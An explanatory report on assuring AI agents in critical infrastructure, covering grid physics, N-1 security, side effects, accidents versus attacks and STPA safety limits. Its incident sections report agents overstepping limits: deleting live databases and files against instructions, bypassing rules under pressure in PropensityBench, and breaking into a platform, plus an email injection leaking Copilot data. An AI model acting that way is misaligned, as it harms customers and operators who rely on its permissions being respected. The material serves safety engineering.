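# Assuring AI Agents in Critical Infrastructure Against Unintended Side Effects

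## How an agent can overload a grid while doing its task

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Engineers increasingly propose such agents for critical infrastructure, the systems that supply electricity, water, communications, transport and computing. Assurance means gathering evidence and judging from it whether an agent is safe enough for a stated use in these systems. Some of the accidents it has to prevent happen when an agent completes its task but harms the system around it in the process. Such harm is a side effect, a change the agent causes in its surroundings that its goal neither includes nor penalizes.

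Agents on a power grid come in two kinds. A learned controller is a neural network trained, often by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score), to turn measurements of voltages and line flows into switching commands or generator settings. A language model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that acts by calling software tools, such as a program that computes power flows or an interface that opens and closes switches.

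Most language model agents run a loop, which *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes as observing, reasoning, acting and updating a memory. Traditional automation follows a sequence that an engineer wrote in advance, whereas an agent can create a new one. This makes the agent useful, but it also means that nobody may have studied the sequence before it runs. Training a model to predict the next word also gives it no mechanism for enforcing physical laws or line limits, according to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026), and its wrong numbers read as fluently as its right ones. The paper recommends leaving all arithmetic to trusted solvers. That helps a good deal, but a solver computes only the case that the agent submits.

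Both kinds of agent interact with the physical world through operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. On a grid, these include sensors, control-room software and the circuit breakers that connect and disconnect power lines.

### How power divides among lines

A transmission line heats up as it carries current, which makes it stretch and sag towards whatever lies below. The line rating is the most power a line may carry without overheating, sagging too far or being tripped by its protection. Strictly, the limit applies to current, as *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) notes, but megawatts are easier to work with. Protection here means relays, which measure current and voltage and open the breakers when they detect a fault or a dangerous overload. Disconnecting the line this way prevents damage to it, but its power moves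 at once to the remaining paths.

Control room operators do not choose the paths that power takes through the grid. *Time to AC-t* (Booth, Madadkhani and colleagues, 2026) explains that power in a real network spreads over every available path according to the network's electrical properties. Many planning models instead allow power to be routed along any line with spare capacity. The electrical property that matters most is reactance, the opposition a line offers to alternating current because of the magnetic field around it. On transmission lines, reactance is usually far larger than resistance.

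For a quick estimate engineers use the DC power flow, a confusing name for a method that describes alternating-current grids. Alternating voltage rises and falls in a wave, and at the sending end of a loaded line the wave runs slightly ahead of the wave at the receiving end. The size of that lead is the angle difference. For a line of reactance x between points i and j, with voltages V and angles θ, *From State Estimation to Network Reconstruction* (2017) starts from

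P_ij = (V_i × V_j / x_ij) × sin(θ_i − θ_j)

and simplifies. Suppose that lines lose no power, that every voltage sits at its nominal value (1, in the scaled units engineers use), and that the angle differences are small enough for the sine to equal the angle. Then

P_ij ≈ (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij

Power cannot pile up at a junction. So the net power p_i that enters the grid at point i, generation minus demand, must equal the sum of the flows that leave along its lines:

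p_i = Σ_j (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij

Each junction has one such equation. The equations are all linear, so a computer can solve them together directly, without the repeated guesses needed to solve the full equations.

Parallel lines share both end points and therefore the same angle difference, so each carries power in inverse proportion to its reactance. Suppose two parallel lines are each rated at 160 MW and together carry 300 MW, and the second has twice the reactance of the first. The first line carries 200 MW and overloads, while the second carries 100 MW. This happens even though their combined rating of 320 MW exceeds the total flow, because power does not divide according to spare capacity.

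The DC shortcut leaves out voltage magnitudes and reactive power. Reactive power is the part of the flow that moves back and forth between the equipment's electric and magnetic fields and delivers no net energy. It holds voltages up, but it is hard to send over long distances, so a nearby source has to supply it. DC predictions are often wrong where voltage drops are large, according to *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025). Such errors can be hidden in totals. Booth and colleagues planned future grids for Germany and Texas under both DC and full AC physics, and total costs agreed to within 1.2%. But the German plan contained 8.1 GW of batteries under DC and 16.6 GW under AC, where batteries were also useful for supplying reactive power. Planning a grid is a different job from switching one, but a model that gets the totals right can still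 be badly wrong about the particular places where switching happens.

### Three lines and a maintenance code

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 160 MW, connect a group of power stations to a city. We assume for now that no other path exists. The lines carry 300 MW in total, 100 MW each. The maintenance system shows a code for one line because a crew needs it out of service. An operator tells an agent to clear the code. The agent opens the line's breakers, which clears the code and completes the task. The other two lines now carry 150 MW each, which is 10 MW below their rating, so no alarm sounds.

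The grid has nevertheless lost its N-1 security, the condition that it stays within its limits after the loss of any single component. That component is commonly a line, since outside influences affect lines more than other equipment, as *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening* (2025) observes. *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026) tests each outage separately and leaves the generators' output unchanged, so the grid must already be able to withstand the outage without anyone reacting to it.

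Engineers can run this test without solving the whole network again for every outage. They use the line outage distribution factor, which *Line Outage Impact Factor (LOIF)* (2026) defines as the change in flow on line a divided by the flow that line b carried before it went out. *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization* (2026) then gives the new flow on line a as

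new flow on a = old flow on a + factor × old flow on b

for comparison with the thermal limit. With three identical lines in service the factor is one half, because each survivor picks up half of what the lost line carried: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 MW, which is fine. With two in service the factor is 1, and the last line gets 150 + 150 = 300 MW against a rating of 160.

| Total transfer | Lines in service | Flow on each line | Flow on each survivor after one more outage |
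|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 3 | 100 MW | 150 MW |
| 300 MW | 2 | 150 MW | 300 MW |
| 330 MW | 3 | 110 MW | 165 MW |
| 330 MW | 2 | 165 MW | 330 MW |

Three of these lines are N-1 secure for transfers up to 320 MW, but two are secure only up to 160 MW. The maintenance would have been acceptable if someone had first cut the transfer to 160 MW, for example by running more generation inside the city. A careful language model agent might have run a power-flow solver first to check whether opening this line would push any other line over its rating, and the result would have correctly shown no overload. But the agent also needed to check whether losing a second line would cause one.

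At a transfer of 330 MW, the same action does damage immediately because it leaves each of the two remaining lines carrying 165 MW. The grid was already insecure before the agent acted, because losing any one line would have had the same result.

An overload of 3% rarely trips a line at once. The conductors warm up and sag over some minutes, until one of the lines touches a tree or its protection reaches its time limit. When it trips, all 330 MW shifts to the last line, more than double its rating, and that line trips much sooner. With both lines out, the city is 330 MW short. Frequency falls, and automatic devices cut customers off until demand matches the remaining supply. If the power did have another path, the 330 MW would shift to other lines, perhaps a neighbouring company's, and they might overload and trip in turn. A run of failures in which each one causes the next is called a cascade.

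*Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026) simulated cascades in a similar way. For each line that the wind had brought down, the simulation removed it, solved a DC power flow for the rest of the network and tripped any lines over their limits. On average, 8.6 more lines went out. The limits were screening thresholds rather than the utilities' own ratings. A cascade also does not have to end in a blackout, and the study's combined severity index was about 4% of its maximum.

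The DC equations also omit the reactive power that lines consume, which rises along with the heating. A line's reactance consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. If the same total current shifts from three identical lines to two, their total consumption rises by half, and if it shifts to one, consumption triples. Voltage in the city can therefore fall too far while every line is still within its rating. The 2026 contingency-screening study covers this gap with a separate voltage index computed with AC equations.

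### Where side effects come from

Side effects became a standard problem in AI safety research with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar surveyed the work that followed in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020). They attribute side effects to an agent's actions affecting parts of the environment that its objective and its model of the world don't cover.

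Part of the problem is the agent's objective, "clear the code", which doesn't include the security margin. If a learned controller is scored only on cleared codes, it gets the same score for opening the line at peak demand as for waiting until the small hours, when the city may need only 160 MW. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that minimises travel time and so drives through puddles at full speed, soaking pedestrians.

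An agent with a good objective can still do harm if its model of the world is poor. The same survey describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls and stayed stopped because the birds would not move. The passengers wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars' model did not include the fact that edging forward scares a bird away. On a grid, an agent with strict instructions to avoid overloads can still cause one if its network model (the operator's computer model of the grid, which predicts what an action will do) omits a neighbouring grid's lines or shows a breaker as closed when somebody opened it that morning. Conditions can also come to differ from those in which engineers trained and tested the agent. One robot vacuum cleaner's tendency to catch the hair of people lying on the floor was discovered only after the product reached Asia.

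Some side effects appear later or elsewhere. In the 300 MW case, nothing bad happens until, say, lightning strikes a second line three hours later. Before then, an agent that checks its own work finds 150 MW on each line and records a success, and a learned controller receives its reward. This is again a problem of an incomplete model, since a model that covered a long enough period and a wide enough area would include the lightning and the neighbour. But the remedy is different. Better measurements would have corrected the mistake about the breaker, but no measurement taken just after the switching would reveal the lost margin. Finding it requires calculating the effects of outages that have not happened.

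Saisubramanian and colleagues also sort side effects by seven properties, including severity, whether anyone can reverse or avoid the effect, and whether it stops the agent from finishing its task. Effects that don't interfere with the task are typically hard to identify at design time, and the three-line accident is one of these. It was avoidable by cutting the transfer first, and reversible by closing the breakers again, but only until the second line tripped or the crew started work on the first. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not to suspend the service. Severity is harder to classify on a grid, where the same switching action can be harmless or cut off a city, depending on what fails next.

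### What utilities use agents for in 2026

The agent in the example could open breakers, but the control-room agents that grid operators and their suppliers describe in public mostly advise. The best documented are at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid. They analyse requests to take equipment out of service, the same kind of decision as in the example. When the pilot began in 2025, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that operators would keep the final decision and that the tool's suggestions would "remain advisory". Khuhro, an executive of the company that built the agents, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that they have since gone into daily use. Each night they analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and human reviewers still make the final decisions.

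Khuhro puts those reviewers' daily workload at more than 700 new requests and about 40 hours of analysts' time. Even if all of that time went to the new requests, each would get less than four minutes, so a bad recommendation from an agent that only advises could still lead to an open line.

Other tools also leave the switching to people. EPRI (2026), the American power industry's research institute, has an alarm assistant that recently gained "basic suggested actions", and a study assistant that drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve before it sets up simulations. In Europe, Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs control-room software and briefs the operators. Learned controllers for switching and voltage control are still mostly studied in simulators. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy report, likewise finds that AI is spreading as support for operators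 but is still limited in real-time autonomous control.

Survey numbers are harder to interpret, partly because the surveys cited here don't count the agents that can operate grid equipment. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan assets but only 23% used it in daily operations such as demand forecasting. Operators preferred software in an advisory role for critical decisions. By contrast, S&P Global (2026) found that 27% of utilities and oil and gas companies had fully integrated agentic AI, and that about a quarter of the AI projects they had funded in the past year aimed at full autonomy. Those projects cover every business use, and the companies had already terminated 34% of all AI projects begun that year.

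Regulators do not have the count either. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI system in their operations within 60 days. Some of these inventories may lack detail. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them.

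## How accidents differ from attacks

The city in the three-line example lost power by accident. If an intruder had opened the same line on purpose, the damage would have been the same. Accidents and attacks differ in how often they happen and in what an engineer can find out about them beforehand.

An accident is unintended harm, whereas an attack is harm that somebody causes deliberately, for instance by feeding an agent false measurements or hiding instructions in an email it reads. Accidents arise from the few dangerous situations that an agent encounters during normal grid operation, so an engineer can estimate the accident rate by sampling normal operation. Attackers, however, search for dangerous situations and can reuse the ones they find.

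### One unsafe state in 100,000

An operating state is the combination of demand, generation and switch positions at one moment. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of these states is unsafe, meaning that the agent's choice there will break a safety limit, a condition that must hold after every action and that a computer can check. The agent makes 100 decisions a day, each in a state that normal operation supplies at random. The expected number of accidents per day is

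100 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000

or one about every 1,000 days, a little under three years. That is only an average. The chance of at least one accident in the first year is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^36,500, or about 31%. Ten control rooms running the same agent should expect an accident somewhere every 100 days.

An attacker who knows which state is unsafe and can choose the state needs one attempt. Most attackers would have to search for the unsafe state first. With a copy of the agent and a simulator, random guessing would take 100,000 tries on average, or about 17 minutes at 100 tries a second. The search never touches the real grid, so its operators won't notice it.

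If engineers retrain the agent and the unsafe share drops to 1 in a million, accidents become ten times rarer, about one every 27 years. The attacker's search lengthens from 17 minutes to just under three hours, which is barely an inconvenience. Conversely, locking outsiders out of the measurement system does nothing to prevent accidents in states that arise from the weather.

The arithmetic is based on the doubtful assumption that each decision is independent. Real operating states tend to persist; a heatwave, for example, can last all week. If unsafe states arrive ten decisions at a time, the share of unsafe decisions stays the same, but the bad episodes come only every 10,000 days, with up to ten bad decisions in each. Three mild years might include no such episodes and lead people to overestimate the agent's safety.

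### What changes for the engineer

| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | How often harm occurs in normal operation | Whether anyone can cause the harm even once |
| Value of random testing | High, if the tests resemble real operation | Low, because the attacker picks the case |
| Independence of safeguards | Helps, unless they share data or a design | An attacker can look for one input that beats them all |
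| Response after an event | Restore service, then remove the cause | Shut the attacker out before restoring, and expect a different attempt |

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates realized harm from demonstrated capability, which fits the difference in evidence between accidents and attacks. In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, after repeated instructions to change nothing. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The registry classes the deletion as realized harm and the email as a demonstrated capability, because nobody documented any harm to a customer. The demonstration is reason enough for a security engineer to act, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how often agents go wrong by themselves. The deletion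 helps with that estimate only if someone also counts the times that agents worked on databases and deleted nothing.

Random testing has a similar split. With 1 unsafe state in 100,000, a batch of 10,000 random tests has a 90% chance of missing the problem altogether. Such a clean result is still fair evidence that the coming month, with its 3,000 decisions, will pass quietly. It is almost no evidence about an attacker. (How many tests a given accident rate requires is a matter for the section on failure-rate targets.)

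Safeguards against both accidents and attacks are easy to overrate. If two checks each miss 1 unsafe action in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same action only 1 time in 10,000. An attacker who knows the checks will look for an action that both miss. Accidents can also get past both checks more often than 1 time in 10,000 if the checks share a source of error. For example, if both read the same network model and it shows an open breaker as closed, both will pass the same bad action. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once.

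After an event, nobody knows at first whether it was an accident or an attack, so it is sensible to start with steps that suit both: removing the agent's authority, passing control to a fallback (a simpler controller, a safe state or a human operator) and saving the logs. The agent may interfere with these steps. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that companies will let agents respond first to outages, that this will often work, and that one day the agents will meet a fault they can't handle and make it worse before any human steps in. People would then have to untangle both the original fault and the failed repairs, possibly while the agents kept trying. This is only a forecast, but it is a good argument for a stop control that works without the agent's cooperation.

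### How much the incident counts can tell

Cyera says its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 188 cases without attackers. This is a useful lead, but Cyera sells security software for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in reporting such cases. Researchers have built larger collections with published methods.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with 3,754 records from two public repositories of AI incidents and kept 695 in which an agent failed or did harm while dealing with the people who used or encountered it. It also checked the repositories against each other. One listed 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other listed 16, but only six appeared in both. If the repositories had gathered their cases independently, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 / 6), compared with the 30 they list in total. Well-known incidents are more likely to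 appear in both, so 53 is probably too low, and neither repository would include incidents that companies kept to themselves.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) covers accidents more directly. It collected 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents from the public pages where users of the software platform GitHub report problems. The most consequential failures came during ordinary tasks rather than through hostile misuse. The choice of source must explain some of this pattern, since people who attack software don't usually file a problem report about it. Even so, the paper documents many failures that needed no attacker.

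These counts can't be turned into rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without harm. They do show what kinds of accidents happen, and individual cases show more.

### Four reported cases

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and customer records. The AI Incident Database dates the loss of its live database to April 24, 2026, and the fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatch of login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token and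 found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletion. In nine seconds, one command removed the live database and the backups stored in the same volume. The next day, a Saturday, customers came to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

Crane blames the lack of any confirmation step, tokens that nobody could restrict, and backups stored beside the data they were supposed to protect. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes some of this. Railway did offer narrower tokens, though Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. It also kept disaster backups at another site and recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on April 27 in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes. Railway's web dashboard already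 held every deletion for 48 hours so that a user could undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay there. A control room could easily have the same gap, with a confirmation screen for the operator but none on the interface that an agent calls directly.

The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This is weak evidence, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whenever asked. But the explanation fits the facts. If it is true, the agent had a poor model of the world, like the cars that didn't predict that a seagull would move.

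In September 2026, another developer completed ten repair jobs without trouble but lost most of a project on the eleventh. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the task was to rebuild a test copy of stock-options analysis software and leave the working files alone. In the copy, 614 folders were pointers to the working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, but should have deleted only some 7,300 of them. The rest included the Git version history, which the developer would have needed to restore the other files.

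The agent evidently had permission to delete the working files, although the task required only copying them. Read-only access would have prevented the accident, and a backup on another machine would have reduced it to a nuisance. The only source for this account is the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

The television season shows how an incident list could include an accident that no AI agent caused. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that the first denial from the broadcaster, TV4, did not rule out AI. TV4 then investigated and found human error with no AI involved, as Priestley (2026) reports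 in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The finding is TV4's own, but unless better evidence turns up, this was not an agent accident, so there is no agent's task or permission to describe. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff has to edit the season again, and the launch has moved from November into 2027. The missing safeguard was a working backup, as it might have been if an agent had deleted the season.

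The remaining case is the closest to critical infrastructure, and the parties dispute it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing that many other companies depend on. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes in December 2025. According to Reuters's summary, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a system used by customers for 13 hours. The newspaper's story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also reports that employees said the AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

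Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a further statement in which Amazon said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and that it had no evidence that mistakes are more common with them.

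The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. A role with too much access made the deletion possible, and a person with the same access could have done the same thing. But Amazon's reply doesn't address why deletion was chosen as the way to make the changes. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which would catch a bad plan from either an engineer or an agent.

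### A precedent from ordinary automation

PocketOS recovered from backups, but operators who restore power after a blackout can't undo the disruption people have already experienced. Grid automation has caused unintended effects for years without any AI, and one of them is unusually well documented.

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids, reconstructs what followed in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Automatic equipment at both ends of the line tried three times to reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves, but this one did not. The voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds, and the line's protection worked correctly every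 time.

Many data centres in the area had controls that count voltage dips. A typical setting switches the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours, out of roughly 1,500 MW lost in the whole event. Every customer that lost grid power had a backup running. Grid operators plan for suddenly losing a big power station, but not that many customers. Frequency rose slightly, from 60 to 60.047 Hz, and voltage reached 7% above nominal before operators disconnected equipment that was raising it.

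Every device here did what its owner had set it to do. The danger came from the combination of the utility's reconnection sequence and the data centres' counting rule. Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs power systems for data centres, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so "correlated design produced correlated tripping". This large-scale common-cause failure should worry anyone who plans to run one agent in ten control rooms, because a heatwave that exposes a weakness in one copy will expose it in the others on the same afternoon.

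An accident doesn't adapt as an attacker does, but it will keep recurring as long as the settings that caused it stay in place. After NERC published its review in January 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen or so other states, lists another such loss of about 1,500 MW that February and one of about 3,800 MW on July 22, 2026, the largest in its history. In the 2026 event, a single line fault caused data centres drawing 2,970 MW to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Six days before that event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such loads.

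Neither NERC nor PJM names an AI agent as a cause of these events, and none of the four cases above involved a power grid. Nobody appears to have traced a grid failure to an AI agent so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because if an operator followed bad advice from an advisory agent, the investigation might well record a human error. Most utilities also reportedly can't retrace an AI system's actions, so they would struggle to trace a failure to an agent.

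### Where the distinction breaks down

If the operator's records show a breaker as closed when it is open, a technician may have forgotten to update the entry, or an intruder may have changed it. In both cases the agent reads the same wrong record and makes the same bad decision, and comparing the record with a separate measurement can expose the error. (The section on checking actions describes an experiment with wrong grid records.) But a technician's mistakes can turn up in more or less any record, while an intruder will pick the breaker that matters most and may falsify the second measurement to match.

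A harder case is an agent that knows a rule and breaks it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested language model agents for this in simulations. Each agent had a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions stated that both tools would achieve the same result, warned against the harmful one and described the damage it would do. When the agent called the safe tool correctly, it received an error message attributing the failure to the system. The experimenters then added one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or a financial loss. The benchmark pairs each of its 979 scenarios with each kind of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. The harmful tools involved cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself).

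Under pressure, the agents chose the harmful tool much more often. The worst performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of this tendency. Giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name also raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool's function and the warnings about it hadn't changed. This suggests that the model was reacting more to alarming words than to the consequences.

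The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The test is also severe, because an agent that keeps to the rule can never finish its task. It doesn't involve a power grid, but operators will recognise the situation from times when the approved switching sequence has failed, a storm is an hour away and there is another way to get the job done.

Sehwag and colleagues treat the agent itself as the source of the threat but assume that it has no malice and is only trying to complete its task. This threat doesn't fit the usual thinking about either outside attacks or simple oversights, because there is no intruder to lock out, yet the agent is searching, much as an attacker would, for a route past the obstacle. If a rule forbids it to open one breaker, it may find another switch that has the same effect. Hochstein draws a similar lesson from the incident in which OpenAI's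 agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, interpreting it less as a mistake than as the agents pursuing their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would.

Pressure also upsets the accident arithmetic. Take the earlier agent, with 1 unsafe state in 100,000, and suppose that for 1% of its decisions it is under pressure and the unsafe share rises to 1 in 1,000. The overall share is then

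0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 2/100,000

which means an accident every 500 days instead of every 1,000. Half of the accidents fall within that 1% of decisions, and those are likely to be the hours when the grid has the least margin to spare. Tests that covered only calm conditions would miss all of this and still report 1,000 days.

### Safeguards that serve both

Engineers often can't tell in advance whether harm will come from an accident, an attacker or an agent under pressure, so the most valuable protections work against all three. Narrow permissions are probably the best of these. A token that can only manage web addresses can't delete a database, whoever or whatever uses it. Giving an agent read-only access to the switching interface protects in the same way.

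Limits also have to be enforced outside the agent. Crane's complaint that written instructions are only advisory seems right, since PocketOS had such instructions, as did every agent in PropensityBench. A runtime gate allows an action only if its predicted result stays within the safety limits, so it blocks a request to open an overloaded grid's last spare line, whatever the reason for the request. The gate needs measurements from a separate source, or a single wrong record will defeat both it and the agent. Requiring a second person's approval works similarly if that person has time to check the request.

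Software actions are easy to delay and undo, as Railway's 48 hours show. Delay and undo help less on a grid, because closing the breaker again does little good once a second line has tripped. More of the checking therefore has to happen before the action.

Some common protections help mainly against attacks, and others mainly against accidents. Passwords and encryption keep outsiders away, but the command that wiped PocketOS's database was properly authenticated. Retraining and random testing mainly reduce accidents. A gate that stops 99 out of every 100 unsafe actions would reduce the example agent's accidents from one every 1,000 days to one every 100,000 days, or about 270 years. It would be less effective against an attacker, who would look for the actions it misses.

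## Identifying what the agent must not disturb

A runtime gate can enforce only limits that someone has written down in a form a computer can check, and "avoid side effects" is not in that form. Safety engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to turn goals like this into checkable conditions. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018).

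Older methods mostly examine each part of a system for ways it could fail. STPA starts from the harm and works back to the decisions that could cause it. This suits the three-line accident, in which the grid lost its N-1 security even though the breakers and the power-flow solver worked correctly.

### From losses to a control diagram

The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that the people affected refuse to accept. On a grid these include injuries, damaged equipment and customers without power. Next come hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas want hazards to be states that engineers can do something about, so lightning doesn't qualify. Nor does "the agent makes a mistake", which is a cause. They also advise against listing more than about seven to ten. For an agent that proposes line switching and generator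 changes, a first list might be:

- **Overload:** a line carries more than its rating.
- **Bad voltage:** the voltage somewhere leaves its permitted range.
- **Lost N-1 security:** losing one more component would cause an overload or bad voltage.
- **Islanding:** part of the grid separates from the rest without enough generation to supply itself.
- **Exposed critical load:** a hospital or waterworks is down to a single supply route.
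- **Live line:** a line carries voltage while a crew is working on it.

The phrase "worst-case conditions" is what gets lost N-1 security onto the list, since it harms nobody until another component fails.

The analyst then draws a control diagram showing who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Here the operator gives the agent tasks and can overrule it, and the agent sends commands to breakers and generators. The agent receives measurements and breaker positions and uses them to update its model of the grid. Protective relays, the neighbouring grid company and any other agents act on the same lines, so they belong on the diagram too.

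It can be hard to tell whether an AI system advises people or controls them. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems, one of which warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The software is meant only to advise. But if the hospital makes its use mandatory, they argue, the software constrains the doctors' decisions and becomes a controller. The same could be true of California's outage agents, because their reviewers have less than four minutes for each request. It would be prudent to draw such an agent as a controller, whatever its official role.

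### Four kinds of unsafe action

For each command on the diagram, the analyst looks for situations where it would create a hazard. The table applies the four kinds of unsafe action to the three-line grid, where two lines are N-1 secure only up to a transfer of 160 MW.

| Kind of unsafe action | Line switching | Generator change |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not close a repaired line before the evening peak (lost N-1 security) | The agent does not raise generation in the city while a line is over its rating (overload) |
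| Given wrongly | The agent opens one of the three lines while the transfer is 300 MW (lost N-1 security) | The agent cuts generation in the city while two lines already carry 160 MW in total (lost N-1 security) |
| Wrong time or order | The agent closes a line before the crew has left it (live line) | The agent raises generation in the city only after opening the line (lost N-1 security) |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because opening is a single command; a line left open too long counts as one closed too late | The agent stops raising generation when the transfer has fallen only to 200 MW (lost N-1 security) |

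Every entry must state when the action is unsafe, because an action such as opening a line is usually safe. It must describe the actual state of the grid rather than what the agent believes. An entry stays in the table even if a relay or an operator would probably catch the mistake, because Leveson and Thomas say analysts must not assume that safeguards will work.

The next step is to find causes. In the entry where the agent opens a line at 300 MW, the agent may check only present flows and never simulate a second outage. Its network model may show a fourth line that somebody took out of service yesterday. Or the agent may have asked for more generation in the city and assumed that the command had worked, when in fact the generator failed to respond. Leveson and Thomas describe this last flaw as common. The remedies are, respectively, a better check, a better model, and a rule that the agent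 must read the generator's actual output before it operates the breaker.

The information an agent receives deserves at least as much attention as the commands it sends. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article by Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), describes a Google program that shrinks the computing quota of any service that isn't using all of it. Engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting quotas but understood the measurement of usage less well. In 2021 the program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service and, as designed, calculated a quota to match. The system held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it notified nobody, and the cut caused a major outage when it took effect.

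That program was ordinary automation, but an agent given the same figure could easily do the same. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that STPA has since uncovered hundreds of scenarios in Google's systems, and that each analysis took some engineer-weeks. They don't report how many problems STPA missed.

### Turning the list into limits

Each hazard, turned around, becomes a safety limit. The numbers below are only illustrations, since every grid has its own.

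| Safety limit | What the computer checks for each proposed action |
|---|---|
| Line flow | The predicted flow on every line is within its rating |
| Voltage | Every point stays between, say, 95% and 105% of nominal voltage |
| N-1 security | Both checks above still pass with each component removed in turn |
| Islanding | Every customer keeps a path to the main grid |
| Critical load | Each hospital keeps two supply routes with no line in common |
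| Crew safety | No command closes a line that has an open work permit |
| Pace | The agent changes generation by at most 20 MW in five minutes and switches at most two lines an hour |

If the agent proposes to open one of the three lines at 300 MW, the action passes the flow check but fails the N-1 check.

Limits on how fast an agent can make changes give measurements time to reflect each change and people time to notice it. They have to cap the total change over a period as well as the size of each action. Otherwise, an agent allowed to change 20 MW at a time could make ten such changes in a minute. These limits can also do harm, because an agent that has used up its allowance can't relieve an overloaded line. An exception for actions that reduce an existing overload would solve this, provided that those actions still pass the other checks.

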